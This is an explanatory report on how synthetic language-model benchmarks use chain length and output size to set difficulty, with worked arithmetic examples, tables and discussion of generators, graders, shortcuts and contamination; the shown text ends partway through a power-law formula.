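# Chain length and output size as difficulty controls in synthetic language-model benchmarks

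## Synthetic benchmarks and their difficulty settings

A benchmark is a set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in many of them people wrote or collected the problems. In a synthetic benchmark a computer program produces both the problems and their correct answers. The program takes settings, so a designer can ask for easy problems or hard ones, and for as many of either as an experiment needs. (Some researchers also call test questions synthetic when a language model wrote them. The word has a narrower sense here: an ordinary program builds the problem and computes its answer.)

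A difficulty parameter is a number that the designer gives to the program that generates the problems, and raising it is meant to make them harder. This report focuses on two such parameters. Chain length, written k, is the number of steps that a model must carry out in order, each using the result of the one before. Output size, written m, is the number of items that the final answer must contain. Whether raising k or m increases difficulty by controlled amounts is an empirical question. It is hard to answer because a model can also fail a long problem for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. Its response may exceed the length limit, or its answer may be in a format that the scoring program cannot read.

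### A running example

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on a task that makes a convenient example. It starts from a number C(0) and two lists of numbers, A and B. Each step multiplies the current value by the next entry of A and adds the next entry of B:

C(i+1) = A(i) × C(i) + B(i)

Take C(0) = 2, A = (2, −1, 3) and B = (1, 4, 2). The three steps run as follows.

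- C(1) = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5
- C(2) = −1 × 5 + 4 = −1
- C(3) = 3 × (−1) + 2 = −1

So the chain is 5, −1, −1, which takes only school arithmetic to work out. Raju and Netrapalli chose lists for which all the numbers, including the results, stay between −9 and 9 at every length, so longer problems have more steps but the same range of numbers.

In their version, the model reports the whole chain, including the starting value, so a 50-step problem requires 51 numbers and a 100-step problem requires 101. If accuracy drops between the two, we can't tell from the scores whether the extra steps or the extra output caused the drop. Running the chain for k steps but asking only for the last m values separates the two effects. The correct answers for the lists above are as follows.

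| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 5 | not possible | not possible |
| k = 2 | −1 | 5, −1 | not possible |
| k = 3 | −1 | −1, −1 | 5, −1, −1 |

The only constraint is that the output size m cannot exceed the chain length k, since a chain of k steps yields k new values. A designer can hold m at 1 while raising k from 3 to 300, or hold k at 300 while raising m from 1 to 300. Some popular tasks, in their usual form, don't let the designer vary the two separately. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the answer is the list of moves, so more steps mean more output.

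Output size (m) counts only the final answer, so a small m does not guarantee a short response. A model asked for only the last value of a 300-step chain will probably write out most of the other 299 values first.

### From generator to score

A generator is the program that makes the problems. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes a collection of 50 generators with a typical interface. Each takes a seed and a difficulty setting and returns a prompt, a reference answer and a scoring function. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, so that anyone can recreate the same problem. For the running example, the generator would receive k = 3, m = 2 and a seed, draw the two lists, run the three steps and store "−1, −1" as the reference answer. The prompt is the text given to the model, and it would contain the lists, the rule and an instruction on how to write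 the answer.

A generator usually has settings besides those that control difficulty. In *REASONING GYM*, a library of over 100 generators, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) distinguish difficulty parameters, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word, from stylistic ones, such as variable names and number formats, which are not supposed to affect difficulty. Sileo and colleagues' generators instead accept a single difficulty level and convert it into quantities suited to the task, perhaps plan length and variable count together. This is convenient for producing training data but makes failures harder to explain, because several quantities change from one level to the next.

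A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Most current models first write a chain of thought, the intermediate working that leads to the answer. A reasoning model is one trained to do this at length. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate on one problem. The working and the answer usually share this budget, so a long chain of thought may leave no tokens for the answer. A response that reaches the limit is cut off, which is called truncation.

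Next, an answer reader has to find the answer in the response. Raju and Netrapalli told the models to write the keyword CHAIN, an equals sign and a list in square brackets, which a simple program can locate. If the reader cannot extract an answer from a finished response, this is a parse failure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% asked for structured output. Producing such output can itself be hard for a model, and they recommend measuring that skill separately.

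The grader comes last and compares the extracted answer with the reference. It usually does this by exact matching, which Bean and colleagues found in 81.3% of the benchmarks, alone or with other metrics. Some tasks need a more tolerant grader, because a set can be listed in any order and a puzzle may have several valid solutions. The running example has one right answer, and Raju and Netrapalli gave no partial credit, so an answer with 299 of 300 values correct counts as a failure. Task accuracy is then the share of problems whose whole answer is correct. Measuring it for one model at several values of a difficulty parameter, under fixed conditions, gives a difficulty curve.

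A program that computes its own answers can still get them wrong. Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections and confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators in SynLogic. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full credit to any answer that was not empty, so a difficulty curve based on it would stay near 100% however hard the problems became. One SynLogic generator could display constraints that contradicted its stored solution, and in those cases even a perfect reasoner would lose marks. The audit was neither blind nor independent, and Sileo and colleagues warn against using it to rank the libraries. Still, an odd-looking difficulty curve is a reason to inspect the generator and the grader before drawing conclusions about the model.

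### Why designers want adjustable difficulty

Fixed tests become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level observed on it. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in only eight months.

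If the best models all reach 98% at k = 20, a benchmark with a difficulty parameter can test them at k = 200. But the evidence that synthetic benchmarks last longer is thin. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation among the fully synthetic ones, but those were also recent, and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated whatever their design. Test-set size was the other consistent predictor, with larger sets less saturated. This gives generators an advantage, since making more problems costs almost nothing, although running models on them is more expensive.

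The problems in a fixed test, or their solutions, may also appear in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from public software projects, is the best-documented recent case. In tests reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one model used up to 15 turns per problem to try to elicit memorized details from three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the official fix or specifics of the problem statement word for word on some tasks. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the task's identifier.

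GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, also shows signs of memorisation. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores for four small open models, where a high score suggests memorised text. The scores ranged from 21.2% to 78.1% on GSM8K but stayed below 10% on iGSM, a synthetic counterpart. When the researchers kept the GSM8K problems but redefined the arithmetic operators, so that the new texts could not have appeared in any training data, every model scored zero.

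A model can't recall the answers to newly generated problems, but its developers may have trained it on problems of the same kind. *Frontier Learning* (2026) notes that such generated problems are increasingly part of training, and Reasoning Gym exists largely for that purpose. Training on one type of task can also improve performance on another. After Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on Reasoning Gym's algorithmic tasks, its score on the algebra tasks rose from about 24% to 53%. A high score on a synthetic benchmark may therefore be partly due to training on similar or related tasks, even when every problem is new.

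The third complaint about fixed tests, that they contain few hard problems, bears most directly on difficulty curves. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a test is partly saturated and partly leaked, much of its remaining useful information comes from a small number of difficult items. GSM8K has few such items. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimates that its test problems require from 2 to 12 arithmetic operations each, with most requiring around 3 or 4 and only 26 requiring exactly eight. Those 26 problems are about 2% of the test set, which has 1,319 questions according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026).

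Twenty-six problems are too few to measure accuracy precisely at a given difficulty. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 19 percentage points either way, so a true accuracy of 35% would be hard to tell from one of 65%. With 200 problems, the number that Raju and Netrapalli typically used at each length, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. Not all synthetic benchmarks use samples this large. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses generators that can supply a near-infinite number of problems, but by default it averages results across 20 problems per setting, fewer than GSM8K has at eight operations.

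The hard items in a fixed test can be both scarce and flawed. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. This is roughly what one should expect, because improving models solve the sound problems and leave the broken ones as a larger share of the failures.

To address the shortage in GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues built a generator for problems of the same type. It creates a random network of quantities in which some depend on others, picks one quantity to ask about, and counts the fewest operations needed to find its value. It keeps the networks with the required count and uses templates about zoos, schools or film festivals to turn them into word problems. Designers can set the operation count as high as they like. On the hardest version, accuracy first fell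 below 50% at 6 operations for the small model Llama-3.1-8B and at 100 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K problems stop at 12 operations, so they could not have located both points.

This control over difficulty makes the tasks less realistic. Raju and Netrapalli say that their tasks have no direct practical interest, because a language model could easily write code to solve them. A score on the running example is evidence of how well a model carries out many simple steps without a mistake, and calling that "reasoning" requires a further argument.

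### What counts as a smooth curve

In the rest of this report, a difficulty curve is smooth if it falls steadily as the parameter rises and if accuracy at tested levels predicts accuracy at untested ones. It need not be a straight line. Suppose a model scores 90% at 10 steps, 70% at 20 and 50% at 30. If the curve is smooth, accuracy at 25 steps should be near 60%, within sampling error. A score of 20% would mean that the parameter does not control difficulty the way its designer expected.

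A cliff is a sudden drop in accuracy over a narrow range of the difficulty parameter, and it makes results too sensitive to the choice of test level. Two models whose cliffs are at 48 and 52 steps are nearly equal, but they might score 5% and 95% on a benchmark fixed at 50 steps. Cliffs are also hard to establish. Stojanovski and colleagues describe a "difficulty cliff" in Reasoning Gym, with OpenAI's o3-mini dropping 71.9% on code tasks from the easy configuration to the hard one. But they compared only those two configurations, so the drop could equally have been gradual.

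A plateau is a range over which the difficulty parameter rises but accuracy stays the same. Some flatness is unavoidable near 100% and near zero, and means only that the problems are too easy or too hard for that model. A plateau at 60% is harder to explain. Either raising the parameter does not make the problems harder, or the model fails a fixed share of them for a reason unrelated to the parameter. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

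In a reversal, accuracy rises again as the setting meant to make the problems harder increases. The curve may then cross 50% more than once, so no single length marks the limit of what the model can handle. Raju and Netrapalli found broadly similar erratic behaviour on one of the simplest tasks they tried, adding two numbers of equal length. Their formula for accuracy described two of the models well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths, so they wrote a new prompt that prescribed a single digit-by-digit procedure. With that prompt, Gemini's accuracy followed the formula. The model and the difficulty parameter were the same in both experiments, so the smoothness of the curve, at least in this case, also depended on the prompt.

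## Chain length as a difficulty control

The simplest way to set the chain length is to repeat one rule k times, as in the running example. This fixes how many steps appear in the problem, but a solver may be able to skip some of them. More careful generators start with the question and count only the steps its answer depends on. With either method, other features of the problem, such as the length of the prompt and the size of the numbers, tend to grow with the chain.

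### How generators impose a number of steps

The random network behind each GSM-∞ problem by Zhou and colleagues is a computational graph, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow leads from a quantity to one computed from it. Suppose that a random graph yields these statements:

- North Zoo has 3 lions.
- North Zoo has twice as many penguins as lions.
- South Zoo has 4 fewer lions than North Zoo has animals.

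The generator picks a query node at random, such as the number of lions in South Zoo. It then topologically sorts the quantities the query depends on, so that each comes after everything needed to compute it and the query comes last. In this example, the order is lions in North Zoo (3), penguins in North Zoo (6), animals in North Zoo (9), and lions in South Zoo (5). Zhou and colleagues take this list as the shortest solution path, and it contains three operations. One of them, the addition, is implicit because no statement mentions it. The solver has to infer that the animals in North Zoo are its lions and penguins.

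A designer cannot directly specify an exact number of operations, such as eight. Setting the number of variables controls the count only approximately, so the generator has to filter the graphs afterwards.

To lengthen a problem without changing its answer, the generator adds noise nodes, and every arrow between the original graph and the noise points toward the noise. For example, it might add "South Zoo has 5 more parrots than North Zoo has penguins". Nothing on the solution path depends on the parrots, so the answer is still 5, but the sentence looks as relevant as the others. This is why most of the added arrows connect noise directly to the original quantities.

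Problems with the same number of operations can differ in difficulty. The generator can also produce reverse problems, which give a total and leave out one of the quantities that make it up. On the medium subset, 17 of 18 models did worse on reverse problems than on forward ones.

*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the filtering by building each problem backwards. The generator starts from the query and writes a rule that would yield it. It then writes the facts or further rules that this rule needs, and continues until it reaches the requested depth. It adds distracting facts and rules last.

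Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, keep to the simpler approach and apply operations from a fixed set N times, with N running from 5 to 50 in steps of five. The mix of operations is the same at every length. There are three tasks:

- The model tracks the contents of a 3×3 grid while operations rotate it, swap its corners or shift a row.
- The model tracks seven variables, which must always hold different digits, while operations shift the values around or set one variable to the sum of two others.
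- The model tracks relations among ten agents. Each step adds an alliance or a rivalry, and the model must then update every relation that the new one implies.

A step in the third task can change many of the 45 pairs at once, so it is a much larger unit than a step in the other two. This may partly explain why almost every attempt beyond five steps failed on that task, while the best models kept some accuracy at 50 steps on the others. Step counts are comparable only within a task.

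Each puzzle in *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) describes several people, for instance by sock colour and the music they last heard. It then lists statements to apply in order, such as "the people wearing green socks put on yellow gloves", and ends with a question about one attribute of one person, called the person of interest. The benchmark sets three properties of the puzzles independently:

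- Task length (N) is the number of statements: 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- Intrinsic difficulty (d) runs from 1 to 10. It sets the number of people and attributes, the number of values an attribute can take, and the maximum number of conditions and changes in a statement.
- The needle-to-hay ratio is the percentage of statements that update the person of interest. The remaining statements update only other people and serve as distractors.

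With N = 100, the puzzle always has 100 statements, of which five are relevant at a ratio of 5% and 95 at a ratio of 95%. The generator can guarantee these numbers because it tracks everyone's state as it writes. It gives each relevant statement conditions that the person of interest meets at that moment, and it rejects any distractor that would change that person. By contrast, the setting d changes the people, the attributes and the statements together, so a drop in accuracy between d = 3 and d = 5 has several possible causes.

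*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls the number of steps only indirectly. The model receives a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and must decide whether the rules can produce a given string. The benchmark varies the number of rules, up to several hundred, and the string length, from 1 to 50 symbols. Each rule either splits one symbol into two or replaces one symbol with a finished piece of the string. Deriving a string of ℓ symbols therefore takes ℓ − 1 splits and ℓ replacements, or 99 rule applications for 50 symbols.

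Finding that derivation takes much more work than writing it down. Standard algorithms need time proportional to G × ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the string length, so doubling the grammar doubles the work and doubling the string multiplies it by eight. String length in RELIC therefore controls difficulty but is not a chain length, and a curve plotted against it can steepen simply because each extra symbol adds more work than the one before.

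### Nominal and necessary steps

A problem's nominal chain length is the number of steps it contains. The necessary steps are those its answer depends on, and there may be far fewer of them. Randomly drawn grammars are a simple example, since some of their rules can never contribute to any string. Petty and colleagues' generator removes these rules before measuring the grammar's size.

In the running example, a multiplier of zero makes all earlier steps irrelevant to the final value, because if A(i) = 0, then C(i+1) = B(i) whatever C(i) was. Suppose the generator draws multipliers uniformly from the 19 whole numbers from −9 to 9. The chance that a chain of k steps contains at least one zero is then 1 − (18/19)^k, which is about 66% for 20 steps. A solver can start at the last step with a zero multiplier, or at the first step if there is none, so it has to compute 19 × (1 − (18/19)^k) steps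 on average, including the one it starts at.

| Nominal chain length | Chance of at least one zero | Average necessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 7.9 |
| 20 | 66% | 12.6 |
| 50 | 93% | 17.7 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 18.9 |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 19.0 |

Going from 100 steps to 300 triples the length of the lists in the prompt but adds almost no necessary work. The difficulty curve would tend to flatten even for a model that never looks for zeros, because a mistake made before the last zero has no effect on the final value. This applies when the grader checks only the final value. In Raju and Netrapalli's version, the model has to report the whole chain, so every step affects the grade.

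Keeping the numbers small makes resets more frequent. Suppose the current value is 7 and the generator must keep both B(i) and the next value between −9 and 9. Only the multipliers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 allow this. If the generator is equally likely to choose each of them, the chance of a zero multiplier at that step is one in five, compared with one in 19 before.

Overwriting has the same effect as a zero. One task in *nocot-bench* (2026), which tests models that may not write out any working, gives a short configuration file and a list of changes to apply in order, then asks for one final value. The easy example in the benchmark's documentation, *The NCRI domains*, lists nine changes, three of which lead to the answer. The hard example lists 11, five of which do. The nominal length rises by 22% from the easy example to the hard one, while the number of necessary steps rises by 67%.

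In CogniLoad puzzles, later statements can also overwrite earlier ones. If one statement gives the person of interest blue socks and a later one changes them to red, the blue socks matter only if a statement in between has a condition about them. The number of relevant statements is therefore an upper limit on the number of updates to that person that affect the answer.

Other steps discard only some of the information about the previous value. Halving a number and rounding up turns both 7 and 8 into 4, so a model that mistook one for the other can still get the correct result. *nocot-bench* has a task made of such steps, with values that stay between 1 and 20. Its documentation describes this task as the benchmark's cleanest test of serial depth, and notes the caveat that a wrong intermediate value can still lead to the right final number.

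Chapra and colleagues compared each step that models wrote down with the correct step, and found that 14.5% of correct answers followed an earlier mistake. They call these lucky guesses, and in 20 cases from the task about alliances they found no valid alternative route to the answer. On the task with seven variables, a model can also make a mistake and still answer correctly if a later step overwrites the wrong value before anything uses it.

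### Making every step count

The most direct fix is to forbid steps that reset the chain. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Accuracy* for algebra problems in which each step adds, subtracts or multiplies by a small number. Their generator requires the running result to stay non-zero and between −50,000 and 500,000, which rules out multiplying by zero.

The same rule would not work for the running example, because each step also adds B(i). A zero multiplier resets the value to B(i), which is usually not zero and would pass the check. The generator therefore has to exclude zero from the multipliers. Two different inputs to a step then always give two different outputs, so a single mistake anywhere in the chain changes the final value.

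Such bans can limit chain length. In another *nocot-bench* task, a potion changes colour with each ingredient, and the generator never repeats a colour within a sequence. This prevents the potion from returning to an earlier state, but with ten colours it also limits problems to nine steps.

A second repair keeps all the steps but counts only the necessary ones. The generator works backwards through the finished problem, starting with the value that the question asks for. When it reaches a step that produces a needed value, it marks the step and adds the step's inputs to the list of needed values. Unmarked steps are not needed for the answer. The designer can then keep only problems with the required count, as Zhou and colleagues do, or sort the problems by the new count. *nocot-bench* did the latter for a task about predicting what short computer programs print. A revised version orders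 the problems by the number of dependent steps that run, since a long program may execute very little of its code.

Counting dependencies does not catch every step that has no effect on the answer. A step that multiplies C(i) by zero still has C(i) as an input, so the backward pass would mark C(i) and all the steps before it. A quick extra check is to change the starting value, rerun the chain and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the steps in between have removed the starting value's effect, although a chain of halvings may also fail this test for some pairs of starting values and pass it for others.

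The remaining danger is a shortcut, a method that gets the right answer without doing the intended work. To look for one, a designer writes small programs that ignore most of the problem and scores them the same way as models. For the running example with uniform multipliers, one such program could run only the last ten steps from an arbitrary starting value. It would be right whenever those steps include a zero multiplier, which happens 42% of the time, and its score would be about the same at 20 steps as at 300.

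Searches of this kind turned up serious problems in *nocot-bench*, and *The NCRI domains* reports them task by task:

- In one task, the model has to find the most common result in a list of calculations. No wrong value occurred more than twice, so a program could stop at the first value it saw three times and always be right. A revised version with 48 calculations closes this gap.
- In another, one of a set of distances between trail markers is inconsistent with the rest. Checking small groups of three statements solves a larger share of the problems at the harder levels, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted.
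- In a third, one line of a long calculation is wrong. Later lines use the earlier results exactly as printed, so checking a few lines at a time was enough to solve the hardest problems completely, and these do not count towards the score.

Yes-or-no questions are especially easy to answer correctly for the wrong reasons, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Petty and colleagues describe a model that correctly rejected an invalid string, but did so because the string lacked a symbol that was not in the grammar and would itself have made the string invalid. Most of their invalid strings are random sequences of symbols, and a model may be able to recognize some of them by superficial features. Their code can also make invalid strings by slightly editing valid ones, and they recommend this harder kind for testing stronger models.

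### What else rises with chain length

Even when every step is necessary, a longer problem usually differs from a shorter one in ways other than chain length. One is the total number of operations, which can exceed the sequential depth, the length of the longest run of operations in which each needs the previous result. For example, a problem might apply five operations to each of four separate starting numbers, then combine the four results with three additions. It has 23 operations but a sequential depth of only seven, because each starting number goes through five operations and the results can then be added in two rounds. A single chain of 23 operations has a depth of 23. Zhou and colleagues count total operations, so a 23-operation problem in GSM-∞ could have either shape or something in between. A designer can find out which quantity matters by holding the total at 23 and varying the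 depth.

Patil and colleagues test chains of 1 to 12 dependent steps in one experiment and sums of 2 to 200 independent products in another. They overstate the separation between their nine difficulty settings when they describe them as fully isolated from each other. Their test of nesting depth uses expressions such as 3 + 7 × (6 + 5 × (…)), which a solver has to work out from the inside, one operation after another, so these are also sequential chains, written in a different order. The chains and the sums also both take more text to write out as the setting rises.

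Sequential depth also depends partly on the solver's method. In the running example, a solver can combine the steps "multiply by 2 and add 1" and "multiply by −1 and add 4" into "multiply by −2 and add 3" without knowing the current value. Repeated pairing can reduce sixteen steps to one in four rounds, which takes more arithmetic in total but far fewer sequential operations. Combining steps is much more laborious when they depend on the current value, for example subtracting 9 from numbers above 10 and doubling all others, because the solver has to keep track of every case.

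Later steps in a chain may also be harder than earlier ones. If multipliers range from −9 to 9, excluding zero, and the values have no limit, the running value grows about fourfold per step on average and has around 13 digits after 20 steps. Only the late steps then involve long multiplication. Patil and colleagues' limits reduce this growth but still allow six-digit numbers. Zhou and colleagues keep all values on the solution path positive and below 1,000.

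For the running example, a strict limit of −9 to 9 would push the generator towards the easy multipliers 1 and −1. The generator could instead wrap the result of each step back into that range by adding or subtracting 19 as often as needed. The range contains 19 values, and because 19 is prime, every non-zero multiplier still sends different inputs to different outputs. With 20 values, multiplying by 2 would send both 1 and 11 to 2. Wrapping adds one operation to every step, regardless of chain length.

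Problems with the same number of steps can also differ in the kinds of steps they require. One *nocot-bench* task gives a bakery order and exactly five changes to it. The easy version names items directly, and the hard version includes phrases such as "the item right after the bagel". Models found the hard version harder at the same length. *seqBench*, by Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, sets the number of actions separately from the number of times the solver must double back, for example to fetch a key for a locked door. A designer studying chain length should therefore keep the mix of step types constant, as Chapra and colleagues do, and check that it is constant in the finished problems.

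Prompt length is the hardest factor to separate from chain length, since more steps usually take more text to describe. In the running example, every prompt can instead contain lists of 300 entries and an instruction to carry out only the first k steps, so that the prompts for k = 10 and k = 300 differ in a single number. The model must still stop in the right place, and numbering the entries would make that easier.

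Zhou and colleagues pad the word problems in GSM-∞ with filler to fixed lengths of about 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, so that problems with few and many operations are equally long. Kaiser and colleagues object that noise and difficulty in GSM-∞ are still not independent of task length. This is partly unavoidable, because each new relevant sentence displaces a sentence of filler if the total length is fixed, and increases the total length if the filler is fixed. The same trade-off applies to CogniLoad, where raising the share of relevant statements at a given N removes distractors. No single series can hold both constant, but a designer can run one series with a fixed total length and another with a fixed amount of filler. If accuracy falls in a similar way in both, neither prompt length nor the amount of filler is likely to be the main cause.

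The kind of filler matters too. Zhou and colleagues compared a model that read the whole prompt with a retrieval system, which gave the model only the passages most similar to the question. The retrieval system did better when the filler was generic sentences about the sky and the trees, or commentary invented by another model, but it could not separate GSM-∞'s own noise from the essential statements. Generic filler thus equalises prompt lengths but leaves the relevant part easy to find, while with realistic noise the model must also work out which statements are relevant. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that unusual numbers in the noise, to which they had not applied their limits on values, sometimes confused the models.

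## Output size as a difficulty control

Raising the output size (m) can make a problem harder even when the chain length stays the same. Every extra item in the answer is another chance to make a mistake, and under exact matching one mistake fails the whole problem. Each new item also has to fit with more earlier text. For example, the next entry in a list depends on which entries have already been written. Finally, a longer answer leaves fewer tokens for reasoning.

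The number of tokens an answer uses depends on its format as well as on the number of items, m. Suppose the token budget is 8,000 and the answer has 1,000 items. At two tokens per item, the answer leaves 6,000 tokens for reasoning. At seven tokens per item, perhaps because every item needs its own labelled line, it leaves only 1,000. A model that drafts the full answer in its chain of thought before copying it out uses twice as many tokens on the answer, so it would run out of tokens in the second format.

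### Long answers with almost no composition

List reversal nearly isolates output size. In the version used by Raju and Netrapalli, the prompt contains a list such as 2, 3, 5, 7, and the model writes the items in reverse order, each on its own line with its position, as in R[0]=7, R[1]=5 and so on. No item depends on the value of any other, so the sequential depth is the same for four items as for 400. The running example at m = 1 is the opposite case, with 300 dependent steps that end in a single number.

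Raju and Netrapalli tested only the whole-chain version, so a list of 100 items and a chain of 100 steps required answers of almost the same length. The chain also required a multiplication and an addition for every item. From the parameters of their fitted curves, we can roughly calculate the length at which accuracy crosses 50%, rounded here to the nearest ten.

| Model | List reversal | Running example, whole chain |
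|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 items | 100 steps |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70 items | 50 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 170 items | 200 steps |

Only DeepSeek R1 did worse on the chain, which requires arithmetic, than on list reversal, which doesn't. Both Gemini models got further on the chain. Output size may not explain the whole decline, because the prompts also grow with length and the two answer formats differ. Still, a curve from the whole-chain version of the running example is weak evidence about composition, since reversal involves almost no composition and produces a similar decline.

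Recent models also fail at plain copying, an even simpler task. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested strings of zeros and ones from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, along with a list-conversion task at 200, 300, 400 and 500 items. Every model's accuracy fell as the input grew. Accuracy also fell when the strings became more repetitive but stayed the same length. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy the letter b 300 times.

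Two answers of the same size can therefore differ in difficulty because their items differ. When a generator draws items from a small set, repetition rises with m. A list of 300 single digits contains 299 neighbouring pairs, but only 100 different pairs exist, so most of them must repeat an earlier pair. A generator that draws distinct three-digit numbers avoids most of this repetition, but its items are slightly longer.

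### Puzzle size and answer length

In many puzzles, the designer sets the size, which determines the length of the answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four such puzzles, two of which have simple formulas for the minimum number of moves.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. The other n − 1 disks must move to the spare peg before the largest disk can move, and then they must move again onto the largest disk. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks require at least 2^n − 1 moves.

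Checker jumping starts with n red and n blue checkers in a row, with one empty space between the two colours. The goal is to swap the two groups. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. Each of the 2n checkers must advance n + 1 places, for a total of 2n(n + 1) places. Every red checker must pass every blue one, so there are n² jumps, which cover two places each. Slides cover the remaining 2n places, one at a time. The total is n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1.

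| n | Tower of Hanoi, n disks | Checker jumping, n per side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 6 | 63 | 48 |
| 7 | 127 | 63 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 |
| 9 | 511 | 99 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |

These are minimum lengths. Shojaee and colleagues checked every move with a simulator and did not require the shortest solution for the Tower of Hanoi, so a correct answer to that puzzle could be longer.

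In the Tower of Hanoi, going from three to four disks adds eight moves, while going from nine to ten adds 512. In checker jumping, the same increases in checkers per side add nine and 21. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends only on the number of moves, and falls in a straight line from 100% at 50 moves to zero at 250. Its accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi would be 100% at five disks, 94% at six, 62% at seven and zero at eight, which looks like a sudden collapse. In checker jumping it would be 94% at seven checkers per side, 85% at eight, 76% at nine and 65% at ten. The two curves would match if accuracy were plotted against the number of moves.

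Replotting can't fill in missing points, however. No standard Tower of Hanoi problem has a minimum between 127 and 255 moves, so if accuracy collapses in that range, the curve can't show whether the collapse was gradual. Changing the puzzle size may also change more than the length of the answer. In a river-crossing puzzle from the same study, the boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs to transport and three people when there are more, so going from three pairs to four also changes the rules.

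### Setting the output size directly

A designer can avoid these jumps by keeping the puzzle fixed and asking for only part of the solution. Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and asked for the first c moves, where c could be any number up to 1,023. The prompt stayed almost the same while the required answer grew. They also labelled the disks in random order, to rule out memorised solutions, and told the models how to work out each move. The model writes the move's number in binary, and the position of the last 1 identifies the disk. That disk then goes to the next of the three pegs in its fixed cycle.

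With this rule, a model can work out any move without working out the previous ones. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. That disk first moves at move 4 and then at every eighth move, so move 12 is its second move, which determines its place in the cycle. A model may still go through the moves in order, but the task does not force it to. This version therefore varies output size without requiring a longer chain. If the model has to find the solution by itself, adding disks increases both.

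In the running example, the equivalent is to hold k at 300 and ask for the last m values. This separates output size from the number of necessary steps only if no multiplier is zero. A model that reports the final value correctly has then usually computed the other values too, so any difference in accuracy between m = 1 and m = 300 comes mainly from writing out the answer. With zeros among the multipliers, raising m would also raise the number of necessary steps.

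Another drawback of asking for the last m values is that the answer covers only the end of the chain. A designer can instead ask for evenly spaced values, such as every 100th, every tenth or all of them. With k = 300, the answers have three, 30 and 300 items respectively, and each spans the whole chain. The model has to count positions correctly, so numbering the list entries in the prompt would also help here.

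For tasks closer to office work, the generator can set the number of records in a document. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can pull every row out of long business documents, such as schedules of a fund's holdings. The researchers generated the records first, then wrote code to lay them out as a PDF resembling a real filing, so the correct answer is known exactly, however long the list is.

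### Required answers and chosen reasoning

None of these settings controls how much a model writes before it answers. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) scaled the required reasoning and let the task determine the answer length. They ran known solutions to programming problems and counted the lines executed. The easiest level covers 100 to 10,000 executed lines and the hardest 100,000 to a million. At an estimated ten tokens per line, the hardest level would take at least a million tokens to work through without guessing. OpenAI's o1 solved 59.3% of the problems at the easiest level and 16.4% at the hardest.

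One of these problems shows that accuracy can collapse while output size stays constant. The model receives a list of numbers and a target, and must give the positions of the two numbers that add up to the target. The answer always has two items, but accuracy fell as the list grew and reached zero at 1,000 numbers. About 98% of the sums in the model's working were correct. The model usually failed at retrieval, for instance by skipping an entry and then getting every later position wrong by one.

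Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how output length grows in five open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Their output length includes the chain of thought, so it is a different quantity from output size (m). In their simplest task, list lookup, the model receives n whole numbers and a position, and must return the number at that position. The required answer is therefore a single number, whatever the value of n.

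For each model they averaged the output length over the correct responses at each n, and fitted a power law:

log λ(n) = log A + α × log(n/ñ), which is the same as λ(n) = A × (n/ñ)^α

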